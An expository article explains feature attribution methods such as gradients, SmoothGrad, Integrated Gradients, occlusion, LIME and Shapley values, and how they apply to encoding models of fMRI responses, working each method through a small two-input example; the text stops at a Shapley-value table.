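# Feature attribution in neural networks and in models of the brain

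## What a feature attribution is, and what an encoding model of the brain is

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a single output of a neural network. Suppose an image classifier gives a photograph a high score for the label "fireboat". An attribution method assigns each pixel a number for how much it contributed to that score. These numbers form an attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, which can be laid over the photograph. Developers use these maps to debug models, and a doctor could use one to see which part of a scan led to a diagnostic network's prediction.

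Neuroscientists can apply the same techniques to the networks they build to predict how strongly a neuron, or a small piece of brain tissue, responds to an image, a sound or a text. The predicted response is a number, like a class score, so a method that divides a class score among the input features can divide the predicted response in the same way.

### The attribution problem

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define attribution formally in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Their definition uses a function f that represents the network, an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and a baseline x′, which is a second input that stands for the absence of the features. An attribution relative to x′ is a vector a = (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to f(x). They suggest a black image as the baseline for image classifiers. For text, they suggest a vector of zeros in place of the embedding,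 the list of numbers that represents a word inside the network.

The features can be pixels, words or the channels of a brain recording. An attribution can also assign credit to internal units of the network, such as single artificial neurons or whole layers. But f must return a single number. A classifier with a thousand labels has a thousand outputs, so the user must pick one to explain. For a language model, the output might be the loss on the next word, which measures how badly the model predicted that word.

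Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that the problem as stated has infinitely many solutions, because there are as many unknown credits as features but only one known prediction. There is also no list of correct credits to check a method against. Choosing among the solutions requires a further criterion, and the first step is to decide what the credits should measure.

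### Sensitivity, contribution and effects in the world

People who look at an attribution map may want to know how sensitive the output is to a feature. The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ at x measures this as the rate at which the output changes with xᵢ when the other features stay fixed. It requires no baseline, and in a linear model it is the feature's coefficient.

Or they may want to know how much the feature contributed, compared with its absence. The quantity to divide among the features is then a finite difference, f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is a baseline input. Sundararajan and colleagues use a baseline because people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause.

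A feature can contribute to a network's output even where the output has no sensitivity to it. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, but the output is 1 higher than at the baseline x = 0, and the whole increase is due to x because it is the only input.

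Contribution also depends on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, and two standard methods give each feature ½. From the baseline (1, 0), only x₂ changes, and it gets the full 1. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, and neither attribution is wrong.

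Finally, people may want to know what would happen if the feature changed in the world, and this is where attributions most often mislead. Suppose a model estimates insurance premiums from a customer's income and debts. An attribution to debt describes how the model uses the number in the debt column. If the customer actually pays off the debt, other things about her finances change too, and the premium she is charged may not change as the model predicts. Sarpong and Commey stress that attributions become causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state and even more rarely satisfy. Changing one input of a network on a computer shows how that input affects the network's output, but not what would happen if the feature changed in the world.

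### A two-input example

One small function will serve for the calculations in later sections:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + 2x₂, 2), at the input x = (1, 1), with the baseline x′ = (0, 0).

| Features present | Input | x₁ + 2x₂ | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ alone | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ alone | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| both | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 |

In a network, f is a unit that sums its weighted inputs and cannot exceed 2. f can also describe a neuron whose firing rate saturates. Then x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of two parts of a stimulus, the baseline is a blank screen, and f is the firing rate above its resting level in some convenient unit.

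The two features produce 1 and 2 separately, but only 2 together. A rule that shares out exactly 2 must therefore assign one unit less credit than the sum of their separate outputs. Attribution methods disagree partly because they divide this reduction between the features differently.

### Three axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every empirical test they could think of mixed up problems with the model, problems with the attribution method, and artefacts from altering the input. Their axioms are properties that a reasonable attribution method ought to have.

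**Completeness** means that the credits add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

Σᵢ aᵢ = f(x) − f(x′).

In the two-input example, completeness requires that a₁ + a₂ = 2. This matters most when the output is a meaningful quantity, such as a premium or a firing rate, because the credits are then in the same unit. But many different credits satisfy completeness, including (1, 1), (0, 2) and even (5, −3).

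**Sensitivity** has two parts. If x and x′ differ only in feature i and f(x) ≠ f(x′), then aᵢ ≠ 0. And if f does not depend on xᵢ at all, then aᵢ = 0. The name is a little unfortunate, since the first part concerns the change from the baseline, and the derivative, the usual measure of sensitivity, violates it: in the one-variable network above, x would get no credit. A complete method satisfies the first part automatically, provided that it gives nothing to features that have not changed. The converse fails, because doubling every credit of a complete method preserves sensitivity and ruins the sum. (Sarpong and Commey offer raw gradients as a case of sensitivity without completeness, but the one-variable network shows that gradients lack both.)

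**Implementation invariance** means that two networks with the same outputs for every input receive the same attributions. Writing A_f(x, x′) for the credits that a method assigns under f,

if f(z) = g(z) for all z, then A_f(x, x′) = A_g(x, x′).

Two networks can compute the function in the table, one as 2 − ReLU(2 − s) and the other as s − ReLU(s − 2), where s = x₁ + 2x₂. Their outputs match on every input, and training could have produced either, so it would be odd for a method to give x₁ more credit in one than in the other. Derivatives satisfy this axiom because they depend only on the function, but some methods that pass credit backwards layer by layer violate it. The axiom is persuasive for input features but much less so for internal units, where the user wants to know about the wiring itself and the two networks may not even have matching parts.

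These axioms rule out some bad methods but do not guarantee that the remaining ones are good. Wang and colleagues regard such axioms as necessary and desirable, but warn that they may not be enough to make an explanation meaningful.

### Encoding models

An encoding model predicts neural responses from a stimulus. The responses may be the firing rates of single neurons or measurements from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. An fMRI scan divides the brain into voxels, small volumes of tissue that each contain many neurons. According to *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025), a typical dataset has about 100,000 voxels. In the paper's example, the scanner takes a reading every two seconds.

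The first ingredient is a stimulus x, preferably a rich one. For example, Naselaris, Kay and colleagues (2011), in *Encoding and decoding in fMRI*, describe an experiment from their laboratory in which people viewed a long series of briefly flashed grey-scale photographs of natural scenes.

Next, a fixed computation turns the stimulus into a list of features, φ(x). In that experiment the features were the outputs of Gabor wavelets, filters that respond to edges and stripes of a given position, orientation and fineness. Many later studies use the activity of one layer of a trained neural network as φ(x). The computation is nonlinear and the same for every voxel.

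What differs between voxels is a linear readout. The predicted response of one voxel is

r̂(x) = w·φ(x),

a weighted sum with one weight per feature. (A constant term is common and changes nothing below.) The reason for keeping this step simple is that the interesting nonlinear computation should sit in φ, where the researcher's hypothesis is. For Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, the readout can stand for the measurement itself, since electrodes sample a few neurons and a voxel averages over many.

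Fitting the weights takes some care. One dataset that Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, use has people reading 5,176 words at half a second each, with a scan every two seconds. That comes to roughly 1,300 readings per voxel, while a layer of a language model often has two thousand units or more. Ordinary least squares could fit the noise perfectly. Researchers therefore use ridge regression, which picks the w that minimises

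Σₜ (yₜ − w·φ(xₜ))² + λ‖w‖²,

where yₜ is the recorded response at time t. The second term penalises large weights, which is equivalent to assuming beforehand that the weights follow a bell curve around zero. To choose λ, researchers fit the model on part of the training data, predict the remainder, and keep the value that predicts best.

In fMRI, the blood-oxygen signal also lags several seconds behind the stimulus. To account for this, Dupré la Tour and colleagues copy the features at delays of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds and fit a separate weight for each feature at each delay. The model can then learn a different time course for every voxel.

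Researchers test the model on recordings that they did not use to fit it. The correlation between predicted and recorded responses on this held-out data is the model's brain alignment, or brain score. Kriegeskorte and Douglas add that the conclusions a test supports depend on what is new about the held-out data. Accurate predictions of new responses to photographs used in the fitting support a claim about those photographs only, so a claim about natural images in general requires a test on new photographs.

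Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because the same stimulus evokes a somewhat different response each time. The best attainable score is called the noise ceiling. To estimate it, researchers repeat a stimulus and work out what fraction of the variance in a voxel's response is consistent across the repetitions. A model makes the same prediction every time, so it can explain at most that fraction. If the fraction is 0.4, the expected correlation with the response to a single presentation is at most √0.4, or about 0.63, so a score of 0.5 is quite good. Averaging the responses over repetitions removes some of the noise and raises the ceiling.

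A decoding model reverses the direction of an encoding model and predicts a stimulus, a label or a mental state from recorded activity. Its input features are voxels or recording channels, so an attribution would divide credit among these instead of among pixels or words.

### From pixels and words to a predicted response

The weights w indicate to some extent which features of φ matter for a voxel, though Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn that the weights are hard to interpret when features are correlated, and that the ridge penalty makes this worse. The weights don't directly show which pixels or words matter, so finding that out requires tracing back through φ.

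Suppose that φ turns n inputs into m features. By the chain rule, the derivative of the predicted response with respect to input i is

∂r̂/∂xᵢ = Σₖ wₖ · ∂φₖ/∂xᵢ.

In words: take the effect of the input on each feature, multiply it by that feature's weight in the readout, and add up. The derivatives ∂φₖ/∂xᵢ form a table with m rows and n columns, the Jacobian J(x) of φ, so the whole gradient is

∇r̂(x) = J(x)ᵀ w.

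The readout is thus one more linear layer on top of the network, and r̂ is an ordinary scalar output. Methods that use gradients can use the gradient of r̂. Methods that remove inputs and measure the change only need to evaluate r̂ again, and methods that pass credit backwards by special rules start from the extra linear layer. The saturating neuron in the two-input example has the same form, with features φ(x) = (s, ReLU(s − 2)) and weights (1, −1).

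Proietti and colleagues put this into practice. They fit ridge regressions from the layers of language models to fMRI voxels, turn the fitted weights into a linear layer, and compute credits for the words that the person was reading. Their explained output is not the predicted response, however. It is the mean squared error over all V voxels, L = (1/V) Σⱼ (yⱼ − r̂ⱼ)², whose gradient is

∇L = −(2/V) Σⱼ (yⱼ − r̂ⱼ) J(x)ᵀ wⱼ.

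Credits for an encoding model's error also depend on the recorded responses yⱼ. A word that raises a voxel's prediction reduces the error if the prediction was too low and increases it if the prediction was too high. A voxel that the model predicts exactly contributes nothing to the gradient. Credits for the error can therefore rank the same words differently from credits for a predicted response, even with the same network, weights and attribution method.

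## Gradients and paths from a baseline

Any software for training neural networks can compute the derivative of one output with respect to all the inputs in a single backward pass. Gradients therefore take little compute, and several of the most common attribution methods use only gradients. Some evaluate the gradient at the input, some at noisy copies of the input, and others at points along a path from a baseline to the input.

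### The gradient and gradient × input

The plain gradient method gives feature i the credit

aᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x.

Simonyan and colleagues introduced gradient saliency for image classifiers in 2013. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the method treats the network near a given image as a linear model, f(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w is the gradient at that image. A colour pixel has three values (red, green and blue), so it has three derivatives. The pixel's score is the largest absolute value among those derivatives.

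The same issue arises on a larger scale with words, since a word's embedding can have thousands of dimensions. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, score a word by the length of its gradient vector. If the word's embedding moves a small distance ε in any direction, the largest possible change in the output is about ε times this length. The length has no sign, so a word that raises the output can get the same score as one that lowers it.

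Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

In a linear model without a constant term, f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, gradient × input gives each input a credit of wᵢxᵢ, and these credits add up to the output. The plain gradient measures sensitivity, while gradient × input is meant to measure contribution relative to a baseline of zero. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, show the difference with a network trained on 2,000 simulated cases of Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise. The gradient for X₂ was close to 1 in every case. The gradient × input credit for X₂ varied with its value, so it should average about 2, the mean of X₂ in the simulation.

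A natural way to compute a word's credit is to take the inner product of its embedding and the embedding's gradient, which sums the credits of all the dimensions. *ABLE* (2026), a method for comparing language models by their attributions, uses this inner product partly because computing it takes only one forward and one backward pass.

Both methods fail in the two-input example from the previous section, f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + 2x₂, 2). At the input (1, 1), the sum s = x₁ + 2x₂ is 3, which is above the ceiling of 2, so small changes in either feature don't affect the output. The gradient and gradient × input are therefore both (0, 0), even though the output is 2 higher than at the baseline. If f is the response of a neuron firing at its maximum rate, the attribution map is zero even over the parts of the stimulus that drive the neuron.

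### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of deep networks also tend to look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the image, often far from the object. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that the derivatives fluctuate over very small distances. They took one image, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and followed the straight line between the two versions. A person could not tell the two versions apart, and the network classified every image on the line correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably. This can happen in a network of ReLUs because its output consists of linear pieces that meet at kinks, and ordinary training doesn't force neighbouring pieces to have similar slopes.

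Their remedy is to average the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

aᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + εₖ), where each εₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

As n grows, this average approaches the gradient of a blurred version of f. The same identity underlies reverse correlation, a method for mapping the receptive fields of sensory neurons. On an Inception v3 image classifier, Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with σ at 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and using more than 50 copies changed the maps little. In a random sample of 200 images, they found the maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and of Integrated Gradients.

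The evidence for this is how the maps look. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would hide pixels that the network relies on.

In the two-input example, SmoothGrad's credits depend heavily on σ. With σ = 0.5 for each feature, s has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(1² + 2²) ≈ 1.12. About 18.6% of the noisy copies fall below the ceiling, where the gradient is (1, 2), and the rest have a gradient of zero, so the average gradient is about (0.19, 0.37). With σ = 0.2, the top of the recommended range if features run from 0 to 1, only 1.3% of the copies fall below the ceiling and the credits shrink to (0.01, 0.03). SmoothGrad helps with noise much more than with saturation. Its credits are still slopes, so they need not add up to 2.

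The noise SmoothGrad adds to an image can also push pixels outside the range of valid values. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range samples, and estimates their share at up to 12.6%.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with saturation by collecting the gradient along the whole straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. A number α runs from 0 to 1 and marks the position on the line. Their method, Integrated Gradients, gives feature i

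IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In words: average the derivative over the line, then multiply by how far the feature has moved from its baseline value.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at position α, so that g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x). By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)).

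Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

f(x) − f(x′) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα = Σᵢ IGᵢ(x).

A ReLU network has no derivative at its kinks, but its output is continuous there. If the line from the baseline to the input crosses kinks only at isolated points, the integral of the gradient along it still equals the difference in output between its two ends.

In the two-input example, the points on the line are (α, α) and s = 3α. The unit stays below its ceiling until α = 2/3, so the gradient is (1, 2) for the first two thirds of the line and (0, 0) for the last third. This gives credits of (2/3, 4/3), which add up to 2 as required.

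The straight line is only one of many possible routes. For any smooth path γ(α) from x′ to x, the credits

aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (γ(α)) · γᵢ′(α) dα

are complete by the same argument. If x₁ rises from 0 to 1 first and x₂ follows, the credits are (1, 1). In the opposite order they are (0, 2), because x₂ alone reaches the ceiling and nothing remains for x₁. (Shapley values, which the next section covers, average over such orders.)

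Sundararajan and colleagues use symmetry to argue for the straight line. If swapping two features never changes f, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they should get equal credit. The straight line is the only single path that guarantees this for every f. The argument is reasonable, but it is little help in choosing a path for the two-input example, where the features have different weights and no symmetry applies.

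Another axiom, linearity, matters more for encoding models. It requires that the credits for a weighted sum of functions equal the same weighted sum of their credits. Integrated Gradients satisfies it, as do the gradient, gradient × input and SmoothGrad. For the predicted response r̂ of a voxel with readout weights wₖ, linearity gives

IGᵢ(r̂) = Σₖ wₖ · IGᵢ(φₖ).

A researcher with 2,000 features and 100,000 voxels can compute 2,000 sets of credits and combine them with the fitted weights, instead of running the method 100,000 times.

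Sundararajan and colleagues also used the method to debug a network that predicts the activity of molecules. Several atoms received identical credits although they had different neighbours. The researchers traced this to a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of the bonds around them.

### Computing the integral

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m points:

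IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)).

The procedure is to choose a baseline x′, build the m intermediate inputs, compute the gradient at each, average the gradients, and multiply the result by x − x′. With m = 1 and a baseline of zero, the formula reduces to gradient × input.

Sundararajan and colleagues use completeness to check the error. They recommend comparing the sum of the credits with f(x) − f(x′) and increasing m if the two differ by too much. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of f(x) − f(x′), but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. In the two-input example, 8 steps give credits of (0.625, 1.25), which add up to 1.875, or 6% too low. With 20 steps, the sum is 2.5% too low.

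Some recent work uses very few steps. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, uses 8. That may be enough for some models, but it has to be checked by comparing the sum of the attributions with the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. Even if the two match, individual attributions may be wrong, because errors in different features can cancel in the sum. The check also can't detect a bad baseline.

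### Black pixels and expected gradients

The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ means that a feature equal to its baseline value gets no credit, whatever the network does with it. With a black baseline, black pixels never appear in the map, and changing the baseline to grey or white only shifts the problem to pixels of that colour. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, where a map that multiplies gradients by pixel values will never highlight the ball. The multiplication can also add structure that the gradient lacks, since an edge between black and white in the photograph produces an edge in the map.

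Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a baseline with a score near zero, so that the credits add up to roughly the output itself. They also ask that the baseline contain no signal. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero, but if that photograph were the baseline, the credits would partly reflect the altered microscope. They accept either a black image or an image of pure noise as free of signal.

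Expected gradients avoid choosing a single baseline by averaging over many, usually drawn from the training data:

aᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))],

where the average runs over random baselines x′ and random positions α between 0 and 1. To estimate it, draw a baseline and a position, compute one gradient, multiply by x − x′, and average over many draws. The credits add up to f(x) − E[f(x′)], the difference between this prediction and the average prediction over the baselines.

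Suppose the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) are equally likely in the two-input example. The first gives attributions of (2/3, 4/3) and the second gives (0, 1), so the expected gradients are (1/3, 7/6). They add up to 1.5, the output (2) minus the average baseline output (0.5).

A black pixel now gets credit whenever the drawn baseline is brighter at that position. But the credits now explain why this input differs from a typical one, which is a different comparison. In Koenen and Wright's simulation, moving a single baseline from zero to the average input lowered the credits for X₂ by about 2, so a case with a typical X₂ got almost no credit for it. Researchers should therefore say which comparison they want. In a visual experiment, for example, the baseline could be the blank screen that the animal saw.

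### What is an absent word?

Photographs at least have black. There is no obvious counterpart for a word.

Sundararajan and colleagues concede that their embedding of zeros isn't a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so a zero embedding can represent a word with no importance. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four possible baselines for the language model RoBERTa: zeros, the mask token that stands for a hidden word, the padding token that fills up short texts, and the mean of all embeddings. All four leave the special markers at the start and end of the text unchanged, so those markers get no credit.

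*Real Images, Worse Judgments* replaces the user's words with padding and the image with a black one, then reports the share of absolute credit that belongs to each. These shares depend on how much signal each baseline removes, so a finding that a model relies mainly on text could partly reflect the choice of padding. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025), which compares attributions with brain recordings, uses the default baseline for Integrated Gradients in the software library Captum. Using the default is common and convenient, but it is still a choice that affects what the credits mean.

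The mask token is probably the best baseline for models that have learned to use it. A diffusion language model starts with masked words and fills them in over several steps, so the mask token appears at every position during training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that the token therefore becomes a learned representation of "no information here". Most chatbots run on autoregressive models, which predict each word from the words before it. According to the same paper, these models have no trained baseline because they never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information.

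### Paths through inputs that the model never saw

Even with a sensible baseline, the path to the input can pass through points that are not meaningful inputs. If the baseline for a photograph is a black image, the point halfway along the path is a darker photograph, which is harmless enough. But if the baseline for a word is a vector of zeros, the point halfway to the word's embedding does not correspond to any word.

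Liu and colleagues examined this path in language models. In one of their examples, LLaMA-3.2 predicts that a person is "liberal", and the plain gradient assigns the most influence to the word "Columbia". Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline moves much of that influence to the first words of the text. Plots of the gradient along the path show that this shift arises near the start. At α ≈ 0.01, the text is almost blank, and the gradients are concentrated on the earliest positions and large enough to dominate the integral. Liu and colleagues attribute these gradients to attention sinks, the tendency of these models to attend to the first tokens regardless of meaning. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often score highest.

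Their ablation test is better evidence because it doesn't rely on a human judgement that "Columbia" is the right answer. They replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. A larger fall means the method was better at finding tokens the model depended on. Across six models and two datasets, Integrated Gradients did clearly worse than gradient × input in six of twelve comparisons and was within 0.01 of it in five. It did clearly better only with Gemma-3 4B on German–English translation, where it scored 1.34 and gradient × input scored 1.17.

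Liu and colleagues conclude that Integrated Gradients performs poorly for large language models, but the damage from the path seems real in LLaMA and uncertain elsewhere. When they replaced the tokens with padding instead of zeros as a robustness check, Integrated Gradients remained clearly worse in the four comparisons with LLaMA models, but all eight others, including the Gemma exception, came within 0.01 of a tie. They also score each token by the length of its vector of credits, which discards the signs and therefore completeness, the method's main advantage.

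By contrast, *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to choose which tokens to act on when steering a model's behaviour, found Integrated Gradients more reliable than the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, both for text models and for models that also take images. The two findings can both be true, because usefulness for steering is a different standard from the ablation test.

When the mask token is the baseline, training covers both ends of the straight line from its embedding to the real word's, but may not cover the points between them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes this line as a path of states on which the model was trained, which seems too generous. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined the midpoint between the mask token's embedding and a weighted mixture of the embeddings of the four most likely words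 in the diffusion model LLaDA-8B-Instruct. The two ends were nearly perpendicular, at 89.4° on average, and the midpoint was shorter than both ends at 99.4% of positions. The measurement concerns mixtures of words and does not test attributions, but it gives a reason to doubt that a straight line between embeddings seen in training stays close to such embeddings.

*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a path through a layer's activations instead of the input. At each step of generation, the method records the activations with the prompt masked and with it present. It then integrates the gradient of the log-probability of the words in the model's own completion along the line between the two. Summing over the dimensions at each position gives one signed credit per prompt token, and a negative credit means the token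 suppresses the completion. The model reaches the states at both ends of the path, but again may not reach the points between them.

Other researchers use paths that are not straight. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* describes Discretized Integrated Gradients, whose path stays close to the embeddings of actual words. This method keeps completeness but is slow, because it must search for neighbouring words at every step. For images, *FRInGe* (2026) reviews one version that gradually blurs the picture and another that follows a generative model's estimate of what realistic images look like. *FRInGe* chooses its own baseline and path in terms of the model's predicted probabilities, then finds inputs that follow that path.

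*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) describes Geodesic Integrated Gradients, which routes the path around regions where the gradient is steep. This is meant to prevent large credits that cancel in the sum, as (5, −3) would in the two-input example. Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that their approximations of the path can be noisy, and finding a path for every image takes a lot of computation. They also claim that the method preserves all the axioms of Sundararajan and colleagues, but linearity looks doubtful. The path depends on the model, so the credits for f₁ + f₂ generally come from a different path than the credits for f₁ alone. If linearity fails, the credits for an encoding model can't be computed once per feature and then reweighted for each voxel.

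### Same prediction, different map

Even with the method and baseline fixed, a map can change drastically when the input changes only slightly. In the two-input example, the output is 1.98 and the gradient is (1, 2) at (0.66, 0.66), but at (0.67, 0.67) the output is 2 and the gradient is (0, 0). Between the same two points, the Integrated Gradients attributions change only from (0.66, 1.32) to about (0.67, 1.33).

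A deep network's attribution map can be very sensitive to small changes in the input. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani and colleagues searched for small changes to an image that would alter its attribution map as much as possible while leaving the predicted label the same. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) discusses three example images from this work, which cover the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that passes credit backwards by special rules. In all three, the change is imperceptible, but the map moves to parts of the image that a person would not consider relevant.

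In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) went further and chose the new map in advance. In their best-known example, a barely visible change to a photograph makes its map show the words "this explanation was manipulated". The network's output stays approximately constant, which is a stricter condition than keeping the same label.

Ghorbani and colleagues explain this partly by the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 of them. An attacker can change each one by an invisible amount, in directions chosen so that the small effects on the gradient add up. The output can stay the same while the gradient changes. The gradient at any point is perpendicular to the surface of inputs that share the same output, so moving along a curved part of that surface changes the gradient's direction but not the output.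 Dombrowski and colleagues use geometrical properties of the network to derive an upper bound on how far an attacker can manipulate a map.

The altered map still describes the gradient correctly, because the network has a different slope at the new input. Ghorbani and colleagues do not regard the maps as meaningless. But one map does not justify a general statement about which parts of an image the network uses. An encoding model built on such a network has the same weakness, because its gradient passes through the network.

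Some remedies smooth the explanation, either by averaging over noisy copies of the input or by rounding off the corners of the ReLUs before computing the gradient, which reduces the bending. Others change the network. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images also produced cleaner maps, and they suggested penalising large derivatives during training. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small input changes designed to cause errors, have gradient maps in which the structures of the image are much easier to recognise.

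Retraining is a reasonable choice for a developer who has not yet released a classifier. It is less useful for explaining a network already in use, because the cleaner map describes the retrained network instead. In neuroscience, retraining also changes the features φ that the encoding model uses to predict responses, so the researcher has to refit the readout and check whether the model is still aligned with the brain.

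## Removing inputs and measuring the change

Another way to test whether a feature matters is to remove it and run the model again. This needs no gradients, so it works for decision trees and for networks whose internals the user can't see. But it needs many runs, and the user has to decide what counts as removing a feature, because most models can't accept an input with a part missing.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fits 26 published methods into one scheme. The methods differ in how they remove features, which output they examine, and how they turn the results into credits. For now, removing xᵢ means setting it to its baseline value x′ᵢ.

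### Occlusion and erasure

Occlusion removes one feature at a time and records how far the output falls:

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ).

With images, the user normally moves a black or grey patch across the picture, covering one area at a time. With text, the features are words, and researchers often call the procedure erasure.

In the two-input example, f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + 2x₂, 2) at the input (1, 1), removing x₁ leaves (0, 1), where the output is still 2. Removing x₂ leaves (1, 0), where the output is 1. The credits are therefore 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, which add up to 1, although the output is 2 higher than at the baseline. Occlusion correctly measures how much the output would drop if one feature were removed, but it does not divide the total increase among the features.

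Removing one feature at a time can give redundant features too little credit. If f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), removing either feature from (1, 1) by setting it to 0 leaves the output unchanged, so both get zero credit. A classifier that can recognise a dog from either its head or its body could produce an almost blank attribution map. Removing larger patches helps only if the redundant features are close together. Interactions between features cause the opposite error. If f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, removing either feature from (1, 1) takes the output from 1 to 0, so each gets a credit of 1 and the credits add up to 2.

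### Random masks: RISE and LIME

RISE removes many features at once. It covers random parts of the image, runs the model on each masked copy, and gives a feature the average output over the masks that leave it visible. (The Bubbles method, which a later section covers, uses similar masks on human observers.)

Suppose all four masks in the two-input example are equally likely. The outputs with x₁ visible are 1 and 2, and the outputs with x₂ visible are 2 and 2, so the credits are their averages, (1.5, 2). These numbers are only useful for comparing features, because a third feature with no effect on the model would still get 1.25, the average output over all masks. Subtracting the average output when a feature is hidden reduces that third feature's credit to 0 and changes the other two to (0.5, 1.5).

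LIME fits a simple model to the masked inputs instead. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe it with a vector z of zeros and ones that records which features are present. For text, zᵢ says whether a word is there. For images, it says whether a small region keeps its own pixels or gets an average of neighbouring ones. LIME then looks for a linear function

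g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ

that minimises

Σ_z π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g),

where f(z) is the model's output for the masked input, π(z) gives more weight to masks close to the original input, and Ω(g) penalises complicated explanations. The coefficients φᵢ are the credits.

With equal weights and no penalty, the best fit to the four masked inputs in the example is g(z) = 0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 1.5z₂, so the credits are (1/2, 3/2). The fit misses every output by 0.25 because a sum of separate effects cannot reproduce the ceiling.

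The credits depend heavily on the weights. Suppose the full input has weight 1, each input with one feature missing has weight 1/2, and the baseline has weight 1/4. The credits become (1/3, 4/3), which add up to only 5/3. As the weights concentrate further around the full input, the credits approach (0, 1), the same credits that occlusion gives. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's users choose these weights by rules of thumb, and that the credits therefore need not add up to the output.

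### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee's alternative comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its players. Here the players are the d features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i.

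In words: add the features one at a time, starting from none, and credit each with the change in output when it arrives. Then average over all possible orders. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The two-input example has only two orders:

| Order | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 1 − 0 = 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
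| x₂, then x₁ | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Average | 1/2 | 3/2 |

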